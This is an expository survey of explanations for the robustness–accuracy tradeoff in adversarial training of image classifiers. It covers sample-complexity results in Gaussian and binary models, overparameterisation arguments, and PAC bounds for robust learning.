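# Sample complexity, limited data and overparameterisation as explanations of the robustness–accuracy tradeoff in adversarial training

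## The loss of clean accuracy and the explanations offered for it

The robustness–accuracy tradeoff is the recurring finding that training a neural network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs usually makes it less accurate on unaltered inputs. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. In image recognition, where most of the evidence comes from, an attacker can often turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one by changing pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training, the usual defence, trains the network on such images. It blocks many attacks, but *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the tradeoff as hard to handle.

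Three explanations attribute the loss of clean accuracy to a shortage of data. Robust learning may need more examples than ordinary learning, the available training sets may be too small, or the network may have more parameters than the data can determine. A rival explanation is that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from the data distribution, so no number of examples could remove it.

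### Two errors and one training method

Clean accuracy, or standard accuracy, is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right, and standard error is the share it gets wrong. Robust error is the share of test inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in an image move at once by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a big shift in one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others. Robust error is never lower than standard error, because the attacker may leave the input unchanged.

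Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, minimises the average of the worst losses within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

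Here $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its label, δ the perturbation, $f_\theta$ the network and ℓ the loss. The robust empirical risk minimiser is the model that solves this problem exactly, with robust classification error or some other loss in place of ℓ.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it by projected gradient descent. The procedure starts from a random point within the budget ε around the training image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves every value a fixed step in that direction. It then projects any value more than ε from the original back to the edge of the permitted range. After several rounds, the network takes an ordinary training step on the altered image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small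 colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds with steps of 2 and a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale.

This search can miss the worst case, because the loss has many local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which is good evidence, but not proof, that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and it depends on the attack used. One of their networks scored 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

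*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) reports CIFAR-10 results that can serve as a baseline. The network is WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with roughly 36 million parameters, and the attack has twenty steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Standard training yields 95.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% robust accuracy, while adversarial training yields 87.3% and 45.8%. Adversarial training therefore raises robust accuracy by 45 points and lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Error on clean images rises from 4.8% to 12.7%, more than two and a half times the rate under standard training.

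### Two gaps that need separate theories

Comparing these figures with the training scores reveals a second gap. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reported that the adversarially trained network classifies every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with or without an attack. Its robust accuracy therefore drops from 100% on the training set to 45.8% on the test set, a robust generalisation gap of 54 points. This gap is different from the 7.9-point loss of clean accuracy, which compares two networks on the same unaltered test images.

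Robust and standard accuracy can move in opposite directions during adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared its most robust checkpoint with its final one. Robust test error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% between the two, while standard test error fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

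A theorem about how many examples are needed for low robust error does not by itself explain a higher standard error. That requires a further argument that the same shortage of examples also worsens predictions on unaltered inputs. Much of the literature cites results on either gap as if they explained "the tradeoff", so it matters which error each result concerns.

### Four terms with small examples

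Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with high probability. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label is positive above some unknown threshold. A learner that puts its threshold at the smallest positive example misclassifies more than 1% of inputs only if no example fell in the 1% stretch just above the true threshold. With n training examples, the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299.

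Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, as the line y = x does for the points (0, 0) and (1, 1). A model is overparameterised when many different settings of its parameters do this. For example, the parabola y = a + bx + cx² has three parameters and passes through both points whenever a = 0 and b + c = 1. Both y = x and y = x² fit the points, but at x = 2 they predict 2 and 4 respectively. The prediction therefore depends on which exact fit the learning rule selects. The minimum-norm interpolator selects the one with the smallest parameter vector, which has b = c = ½ and predicts 3 at x = 2.

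A consistent perturbation changes the input without changing its true label or target. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) studies these perturbations in linear classifiers. Suppose the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, but a model predicts the sign of the sum of two coordinates. The model is right at the point (1, −0.5). Lowering the second coordinate by 0.6 makes it wrong, and this perturbation is consistent because the true label stays the same. Moving the first coordinate from 1 to −1 does change the true label, so a model would be correct to change its prediction. The usual robust error counts a changed prediction as an error in both cases.

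### What each explanation predicts

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, argued that robust learning has inherently higher sample complexity than standard learning, meaning that it needs more examples. In one of their models, with two Gaussian classes, a single example is enough for low standard error, but the number needed for low robust error grows with the dimension. As the training set grows, clean accuracy should therefore level off first while robust accuracy keeps rising, as they observed on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. More parameters should not help in the Gaussian model, because its lower bound on the number of examples holds for every learning algorithm and every type of classifier. With unlimited data, the robust generalisation gap should close, leaving only the robust error that the distribution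 makes unavoidable. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, surveyed 77 papers and also concluded that models need more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be accurate alone, but noted that most of the formal derivations rest on simple synthetic distributions. This argument addresses the robust generalisation gap and does not by itself predict a loss of clean accuracy.

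The 2019 paper by Raghunathan and colleagues attributes the loss of clean accuracy to limited training data. Adversarial training forces the model to fit a whole neighbourhood around each training example, which can take a more complicated function than fitting the examples alone. With few examples, that function makes errors outside those neighbourhoods. The loss of clean accuracy should shrink as the number of examples, n, grows, and should vanish with unlimited data, provided that the perturbations are consistent and the model class contains the true function. The explanation gives no separate prediction about the number of parameters, p, because a network that already fits all its training data under attack does not obviously lack capacity, and extra parameters do not supply the missing examples. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on fractions of CIFAR-10, from a fortieth of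 the set to all of it, and the gap in clean error between adversarial and standard training narrowed as the set grew. The claim that the gap would disappear extrapolates beyond the 50,000 images available, and the experiment used perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, at most half the baseline's.

The overparameterisation explanation attributes the loss of clean accuracy to the freedom that remains after the model has fitted the data. Raghunathan and colleagues showed in 2020 that in linear regression, adding consistent, correctly labelled perturbations to the training data can increase the minimum-norm interpolator's error on clean inputs. Increasing the number of training examples while keeping the number of parameters fixed should remove this freedom and the loss. Adding parameters without adding examples makes the result depend more on which of the solutions that fit the data the learning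 rule prefers, which can increase the loss if that preference suits the data poorly.

In a second version of the explanation, overparameterisation raises robust error. Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, analysed two-layer networks whose first layer stays random and found that a high ratio of parameters to examples can raise this error. If the number of examples n grows without limit while the number of parameters p stays fixed, the excess of parameters disappears. In their analysis, however, p and the input dimension d grow in proportion to n, so the harm can persist however large n becomes.

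Experiments on image networks do not support the rule that fewer parameters are better. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against a strong attack could end up giving every image the same label, and Rice and colleagues found that the lowest robust test error reached during training kept falling as they widened the network. For linear classifiers, Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that the effect of overparameterisation depends on the regime and on which robust error one measures. The limited-data and overparameterisation explanations both predict improvement as n grows, so changing p while holding n fixed is a better way to distinguish them.

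### The rival view: a conflict in the distribution

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proposed that clean accuracy can fall even when there is no shortage of data or parameters. In their model, many individually weak features together predict the label almost perfectly, but a small perturbation can reverse them all, so no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training examples were few, most clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and reduced it when the training set was large.

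That pattern seems to contradict the narrowing difference that Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Part of the disagreement may come from the range of sample sizes, since they too saw slightly better clean accuracy from adversarial training when they cut the training set by a factor of 500. On MNIST, they attribute the loss reported by Tsipras and colleagues to training that had not converged. With a different initialisation, adversarial training reached the same level of robustness without losing clean accuracy.

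The theoretical dispute depends largely on whether the attacker's changes are consistent. If they are, the best possible standard predictor gives the same output throughout each permitted neighbourhood, so its robust loss equals its standard loss. No other predictor can have a lower robust loss, because a predictor's robust loss is never below its standard loss. The same predictor is therefore optimal for both losses, and a model class that contains it has no tradeoff in the infinite-data limit. Raghunathan and colleagues think this is the realistic case, because people classify the altered images without difficulty. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines exploit brittle features that people ignore. On this view, human vision shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that one can match the best clean accuracy.

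Preetum Nakkiran's variant of the rival view is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but is too complex for the model class to express, so more parameters would help but more data would not. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) support this idea in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, which places no restriction on the classifier. For two-class problems, under regularity conditions on the data, they prove that the robust decision region lies within a distance of order √ε of the best standard one, or of order ε if the boundary is smooth. This limits how far the boundary moves but does not rule out a loss of accuracy, and their guarantee for finite data needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (October 2026)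 instead supports Tsipras and colleagues, proving that adversarial training can leave a constant excess of standard error even with unlimited data.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) found that, within one model, more training examples always reduce a robustly trained classifier's loss on unaltered inputs when the attack is weak but eventually increase it when the attack is strong. A trend measured at a perturbation budget of 4/255 may therefore not hold at 8/255.

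## Two Gaussian classes: when robust learning needs more examples

Schmidt and colleagues base the claim that robust learning needs more examples on a model simple enough to solve by hand. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input x of d numbers. Given the label, x has the Gaussian distribution N(yθ, σ²I). One class forms a round cloud centred on a vector θ and the other forms one centred on −θ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The learner knows everything about the model except θ.

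The length of θ is √d, so a typical coordinate of the mean has size 1, while σ is of order d^(1/4). For large d, a single coordinate carries almost no information about the label, because the noise is much larger than the difference between +1 and −1. All d coordinates together still determine the label almost perfectly. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to ε. A change of 1 would cancel a typical coordinate of the mean, so the interesting values of ε are below 1.

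The learning rule in the positive results is the averaging classifier. It multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results into a weight vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x. Schmidt and colleagues prove three things:

- If σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single training example gives the averaging classifier a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability.
- The same classifier has a robust error of at most 1% once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d, for budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼. For smaller budgets one example is still enough.
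- If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least ½(1 − 1/d). A classifier that gives every input the same label already achieves ½.

The third result also averages over θ, with each coordinate of θ drawn from a standard Gaussian, which again makes the length of θ about √d. So for a fixed budget, the number of examples needed for robust learning grows roughly as √d.

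### How an attacker exploits a noisy average

The robust error of a linear classifier has an exact formula, which Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, state for Gaussian classes of any shape. For round clouds and an ℓ∞ budget it becomes

$$\text{robust error}(w)=\bar\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\theta-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right)$$

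Here Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖₂ is their Euclidean length. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error. The term ε‖w‖₁ is how much the attacker lowers the classifier's score by moving every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight.

Suppose d = 10,000, every coordinate of θ is 1, σ = 4 and ε = 0.5. Each weight of the averaging classifier is then 1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4/√n. The term w·θ stays close to 10,000 whatever n is, but the attacker's term does not:

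| Examples n | Weights with the wrong sign | Attacker's term ε‖w‖₁ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16,450 | about 10⁻⁹ | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 36% | 11,980 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 95% |
| 4 | 31% | 8,960 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | 12% |
| 16 | 16% | 5,830 | below 10⁻¹⁵ | about 10⁻¹³ |

These values are for a typical training set. At n = 4 the robust error is sensitive to which examples are drawn, and it typically ranges from about 9% to 16%.

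With one example, 40% of the weights have the wrong sign, yet the classifier makes almost no mistakes on unaltered inputs. The noise in a test input is unrelated to the errors in the weights, so most of it cancels over 10,000 coordinates. The effects of an attack add up, because the attacker knows the weights and pushes every coordinate in the harmful direction, including those where the weight is mostly noise. When noise dominates the weights, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.8dσ/√n, so the attacker's term, ε‖w‖₁, falls below the signal, d, once n exceeds roughly 0.64ε²σ². That is about 2.5 examples here, and the exact calculation gives about 3. Since σ² is of order √d, this estimate scales as ε²√d, as in the theorem.

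The constants in the published proof are much looser than this. The proof requires σ to be at most d^(1/4)/32, or 0.31 at this dimension, and ε to be at most ¼, so it does not cover the example. At the edge of the range it covers, the proof requires 400 examples, although the exact formula shows that one is enough. The theorem is therefore much more useful for showing how the required number of examples grows with d than for estimating that number at any particular d.

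### The lower bound and its size

The lower bound has to cover every possible algorithm, so its proof starts from what the training data leave unknown. Multiplying each input by its label turns the training set into n noisy copies of θ with average z̄. Because θ itself has a Gaussian distribution, its distribution given the data (the posterior) is also Gaussian. Its mean is

$$\mu'=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z$$

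and its variance is σ²/(σ²+n) in each coordinate. From the learner's position, a new positive example therefore comes from a round Gaussian centred on μ′, and a new negative example from an identical one centred on −μ′.

If no coordinate of μ′ is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ′ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. If the classifier labels a fraction p of that distribution negative, it misclassifies a fraction p of the positives and 1 − p of the negatives, so its average error under attack is at least one half.

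The last step is to find how likely μ′ is to be small enough. Averaged over training sets, each coordinate of μ′ is Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ²+n)), and the largest of d standard Gaussian variables is about √(2 log d). The shift therefore fits within the budget with high probability when n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d). Setting σ² to order √d gives the theorem. The logarithm appears because the budget must cover the largest of the shift's d coordinates.

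The same shift per class defeats every algorithm, so adversarial examples in this model transfer between classifiers, as researchers often observe with neural networks. Schmidt and colleagues point out that the argument also applies when individual inputs are left alone but the class means move by up to ε between training and testing.

At realistic dimensions the bound is very weak. In the worked example it is about 0.05 examples, so it rules out nothing. With σ = d^(1/4) and ε = 0.5, it is about 0.2 examples for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, and almost exactly 1 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The dimension would have to reach about five billion before the bound excluded learning from 100 examples. The unsimplified theorem is slightly stronger. At CIFAR-10 size it implies a robust error of at least 29% after one example, but this lower bound is practically zero after two.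 The √d gap is mathematically real, but it doesn't explain quantitatively why 50,000 images are too few.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, replaced the bound with an exact answer. They consider pairs of inputs, one from each class, that the attacker can move to the same point. A classifier can get at most one of each pair right under attack, so pairing off as much of the two classes as possible gives a lower limit on robust error, which they prove some classifier attains. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, which means finding how to move one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible.

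For Gaussian classes with a known mean, the optimal classifier is linear. Against an ℓ∞ attack, when the noise is equal in every direction, it shrinks each coordinate of the mean towards zero by ε and drops those smaller than ε, because the attacker can erase them. When the mean is unknown, the best rule does the same to the posterior mean μ′. With the settings of the worked example, but with θ drawn from a Gaussian, this rule keeps only about 390 of the 10,000 coordinates after one example. Its robust error is about 28%, while averaging misclassifies almost every attacked input. After four examples, its robust error falls to about 0.01%, compared with more than 10% for averaging. Much of the failure in the table therefore comes from the averaging rule rather than a lack of information in the data.

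Bhagoji and colleagues report that their exact formula also removes the factor of log d between the two bounds of Schmidt and colleagues. For a fixed budget, the smaller bound, ε²√d / log d, is the correct one, because discarding weak coordinates requires fewer examples than averaging does.

### Binary data and the thresholding step

How many more examples robust learning needs also depends on the kind of data. Small convolutional networks on MNIST reached about 90% robust accuracy with little difference between training and test, which fits poorly with a general law that robust learning needs many more examples. MNIST images are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model in which every coordinate is +1 or −1. The class vector θ has d such coordinates, and each coordinate of x matches that of yθ with probability ½ + τ. With τ of order d^(−1/4), one example is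 again enough for a standard classification error of 1%.

Linear classifiers need a similar number of extra examples for robustness here as in the Gaussian model. If n is below order ε²d / log d, any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier has a robust error close to one half. The relevant budgets ε are now of order τ, so ε²d is again of order √d. For budgets above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, regardless of the amount of training data.

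A simple nonlinear step before classification removes the need for extra examples. It replaces every non-negative coordinate with +1 and every negative one with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 can move a coordinate from 1 to 0.2, for example, but cannot change its sign, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with or without an attack. With d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, that error is a few in 100,000. Without the step, an attack with a budget of only 0.1 makes the same classifier wrong on nearly every input, and even the ideal linear classifier, with weights θ, typically fails at budgets above 0.2.

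The prediction held on MNIST. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with two fixed filters. One subtracts ε from each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) and sets negative results to zero, so a black pixel stays black under any permitted attack. The other does the same with 1 − ε, which picks out nearly white pixels. Networks with these filters needed far fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy, and at ε = 0.1 they came close to the best published results of the time. The original network could have learned these filters, so fixing them only reduced its capacity. On CIFAR-10, whose pixel values span the whole range, the filters made no significant difference.

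Fewer examples were enough because something about the data was known in advance. Schmidt and colleagues list such knowledge as one reason the Gaussian lower bound might not hold for real images. The bound averages over almost all possible means, so a method suited to the particular mean can do better. The noise in real images may also be smaller than the model assumes.

### What happens on image datasets

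The theory started from a robust generalisation gap on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network until it classified every training image correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, which they considered still good, so they concluded that it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. A shortage of data could explain the gap, but the result does not prove this, since a different fit to the same images might have generalised better.

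They then varied the amount of training data by taking nested, class-balanced random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They adversarially trained networks on each subset using projected gradient descent, and tested every network against a twenty-step attack at several perturbation budgets. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more images than reaching it on clean inputs. SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, is large enough to show clean accuracy levelling off before robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 has too few images to show whether robust accuracy would level off, and no method at the time exceeded 50% robust accuracy on it.

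For each training set size and test budget, Schmidt and colleagues plotted the best result over all training budgets and network sizes. The best clean accuracy usually came from ordinary training and the best robust accuracy from training with the largest budget, so the clean and robust curves mostly describe different networks. The curves show how many images each goal requires, but not how much clean accuracy a network loses when it is trained for robustness.

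### Sharper results for Gaussian and separated classes

Schmidt and colleagues studied a regime with little noise relative to the total signal. Dan and colleagues dropped that restriction and allowed Gaussians of any shape and attacks measured in any norm. They characterise each problem by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r. This is the distance between the two class means, measured in units of the noise, after the attacker has moved them as close together as the budget permits. The lowest possible robust error is Φ̄(r/2).

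One of their examples shows why the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio is not enough. It compares two problems with unit noise, a mean of length 6 and an ℓ∞ attack budget of 6/√d, which are equally easy without an attacker. In the first, the mean is 6 in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. The attacker can barely reduce it when d is large, and the best robust error is about one in a billion. In the second, the mean is spread evenly, so each coordinate is exactly 6/√d. The attacker can reduce every coordinate to zero, and no classifier does better than chance.

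For a given r, Dan and colleagues prove that the excess robust error, the part above the unavoidable minimum, shrinks in proportion to e^(−r²/8)·d/n, up to lower-order factors. They give an efficient algorithm that achieves this rate and show that no algorithm can improve on it for all problems with the same r. The same rate holds for standard learning, with the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio in place of r. An attack therefore increases the exponential factor but doesn't change the dependence on n. For example, under an ℓ2 attack with unit noise, a mean of length 4 and a budget of 1, the factor is about 33 times larger. Depending on the budget and the length of the mean, the slowdown ranges from a constant factor to one exponential in d. These rates hold as n becomes large with everything else fixed, so they describe the last stage of learning, whereas the √d gap concerns the first few examples.

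Overlapping clouds are a questionable model of images, though. Bhagoji and colleagues compared 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Under ℓ∞ attacks the classes were so far apart that the transport bound was not very informative. For well-separated data, Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, found a larger gap than √d. They studied linear classification where some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust. For a large class of such distributions, the expected robust loss of any algorithm is at least of order d/n, while a standard method that maximises the margin between the classes has a standard loss of order 1/n. Robust learning can thus need more examples by a factor of d even though robustness and accuracy are fully compatible. This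 gap disappears when the budget is much smaller than the distance between the classes, because one of their algorithms then achieves a robust loss of order 1/n.

Training on related tasks does not necessarily remove the need for more examples either. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* considers a network trained on many Gaussian tasks that learns a new one from labelled examples in its input, without changing its parameters. To get within the same fixed distance of the best possible error, it needs one example for standard prediction and order √d for robust prediction under an ℓ2 attack. Unlabelled inputs are more promising, since several groups have shown that these inputs can replace the additional labelled examples in the Gaussian model.

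### From robust error to clean accuracy

The sample-size theorems don't explain the loss of clean accuracy. In the first two results of Schmidt and colleagues, the same averaging classifier has a low standard error after one example and a low robust error after more. The Gaussian model can produce such a loss, but part of it doesn't depend on sample size. Dan and colleagues ran a simulation with 50 coordinates, unit noise and a perturbation budget of 0.1. In one version, the first coordinate of the mean is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1. The best standard classifier uses all 50 coordinates, and by the error formula it has a standard error of 9.6% and a robust error of 19.9%. The best robust classifier must ignore the 49 weak coordinates, which gives it a robust error of 15.9% but a standard error of 13.6%. Both classifiers assume the distribution is known exactly, so this four-point loss of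 clean accuracy would remain with any amount of data. The averaging classifier converges to the best standard classifier, so its robust error in the simulation levelled off above the optimum.

Scarce data does cause a loss of standard accuracy in the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates and a randomly chosen θ. After one training example, the rule with the lowest expected robust error discards about 96% of the coordinates because their estimated means are smaller than the budget. Many of those coordinates are informative, and without them the rule has a standard error of about 0.9%, compared with roughly two in a billion for averaging. After four examples, both standard errors are negligible.

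The limited-data explanation requires this type of argument, but this one describes an ideal rule designed with knowledge of how the data are generated, in a model where four examples are plenty. Adversarial training doesn't use that knowledge. In 2019 Raghunathan and colleagues addressed adversarial training directly by constructing a problem with a convex loss in which one predictor is optimal for both standard and robust error, but adversarial training on a finite sample still increases the standard error.

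## Learning guarantees that hold for every distribution

In the Gaussian model, the learner knows everything about the data distribution except the class mean. Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, assumes nothing about the distribution. The learner has a class of candidate classifiers, and the guarantee must hold for every distribution that could generate the examples.

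Under the best general bound known from 2019 to 2026, robust learning could need exponentially more examples than ordinary learning in this setting. In August and September 2026, *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) and *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Their learning algorithms train many robust classifiers and combine their predictions by vote.

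### PAC learning and the VC dimension

A PAC guarantee requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the learner's classifier has an error of at most α. (In this section δ is a probability, not a perturbation.) In the realizable case, some classifier in the class makes no errors. In the agnostic case there may be no such classifier, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best classifier in the class by at most α.

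The number of examples this takes depends on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of the set, it contains a classifier that produces it. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, V, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. The class of classifiers that answer "positive" above some threshold on a line has V = 1, because none of them can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative.

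Linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin (halfspaces through the origin) have VC dimension V = d. They can label the d coordinate vectors in any way, but any d + 1 vectors are linearly dependent, which rules out at least one labelling. Allowing the boundary to miss the origin raises the VC dimension to d + 1, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains.

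A small VC dimension severely limits what a class can do on a large set of inputs. Sauer's lemma states that on q inputs it produces at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{V}\binom{q}{j}\ \le\ \left(\frac{eq}{V}\right)^{V}$$

different labellings, where the second bound needs q ≥ V. With V = 1 and q = 20, that is 21 labellings out of about a million. In the realizable case, the best possible learner needs a number of examples of order

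$$\frac{V+\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

Choosing any classifier in the class that fits all the training data comes within a factor of log(1/α) of this. In the agnostic case, α² replaces α.

### Adding an attacker

The robust version adds a perturbation map, which assigns to each input x the set U(x) of inputs that the attacker may substitute for it. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x is one example, but the theory allows any map. The learner knows the map and receives only unaltered examples. "Realizable" now means that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. That classifier also has zero standard error, so the realizable case has no tradeoff in the infinite-data limit.

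Early work extended the usual proof for ordinary learning, which relies on uniform convergence. With enough examples, the training error is close to the true error for every classifier in the class at once, so minimising the training error nearly minimises the true error. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* (Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, 2018) applied this to robust error by defining an adversarial VC dimension, which counts patterns of robust errors instead of patterns of labels. For halfspaces in d dimensions, under any norm-bounded attack, it is d + 1, the same as without an attacker. Robust empirical risk minimisation therefore works for linear classifiers, with about the usual worst-case number of examples.

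Another group of bounds uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class can match random ±1 labels on the training inputs and bounds the gap between training and test loss. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) studies linear classifiers with weights of Euclidean length at most W. It shows that an ℓ∞ attack adds up to εW√d/√n to the complexity, and proves a lower bound that matches up to a constant. Khim and Loh independently found a similar upper bound. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights instead removes the factor √d. For neural networks with bounded weight matrices, Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound that also contains √d, whereas an earlier bound for standard learning depends only logarithmically on the dimension.

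The factor √d comes from the size of the attack, because moving every coordinate by ε shifts the input by a Euclidean distance of ε√d. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) covers attacks in any ℓp norm. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a form of that result in which an ℓ2 attack adds no dimension-dependent factor for classifiers of limited Euclidean length.

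For images, the √d term adds little to the standard complexity, which is proportional to the Euclidean length of the inputs and so also grows as √d. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a root mean square of about one half on a scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 adds less than a tenth to the standard complexity of these linear classifiers. The two terms in the lower bound for networks have a similar ratio. These bounds therefore do little to explain a robust generalisation gap of 54 points.

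### A class that robust training cannot learn

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that uniform convergence can fail completely for robust error. Their counterexample starts with 3m inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m of these inputs, the class contains one classifier that assigns −1 to one permitted perturbation of each chosen input and +1 to everything else. No two classifiers assign −1 to the same point.

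This class has a VC dimension of at most one. Two weak points of the same classifier always receive the same label, and weak points of different classifiers never both receive −1, so the class cannot shatter any pair.

Now suppose the data are spread evenly over 2m of the 3m inputs, all with the true label +1. One classifier has its weak points only near the m inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero. A learner given m examples can avoid weak points near those, but the examples don't show which of the remaining inputs occur. Whichever classifier it picks has m weak points, and on average about half of them are near inputs that do occur. For at least one such distribution, the expected robust error is at least 1/4, and the robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combined these classes for all values of m into a single class of VC dimension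 at most one, for which no number of examples is enough for every distribution.

The failure affects every proper learner, meaning one that must output a classifier from the class, including robust empirical risk minimisation. An improper learner can easily avoid it by outputting the majority vote of any three classifiers in the class, which is not itself in the class. No two classifiers share a weak point, so the vote labels every point +1 and has zero robust error.

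Every classifier in these classes labels all the unaltered inputs correctly, so the robust generalisation gap in the theorem occurs without any loss of clean accuracy.

The counterexample also needs a very large number of possible perturbations. If the attacker has at most k options for each input, robust empirical risk minimisation works, and Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour showed that order V log k/α examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows at most 17 whole-number values for each of the 3,072 coordinates, so log k is at most about 8,700. Robust empirical risk minimisation can therefore learn any class of finite VC dimension on such images, but under this bound it could still need thousands of times more examples than the best learner. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any realistic class of neural networks has a gap of this kind.

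### From an exponential bound to an optimal one

Montasser and colleagues also proved in 2019 that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension. Their learner applies robust empirical risk minimisation to small subsets of the training data. It combines the resulting classifiers by boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the perturbed inputs they get wrong, until their majority vote is right on every permitted perturbation of every training example. The final vote is determined by a small number of training examples, which limits how much it can overfit.

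Up to logarithmic factors, this learner needs V·V*/α examples, where V* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. V* is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class for which every combination of + and − outputs occurs on some input. For halfspaces, V* is of the same order as V, but in general it can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, or 2,047 for V = 10.

The 2026 proofs remove V* from the bound on the number of examples. For every class, perturbation map and distribution in the realizable case, on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/α examples are enough to reach robust error α. No learner can improve on this in general, because one of the possible maps allows no perturbation, which makes the problem ordinary PAC learning.

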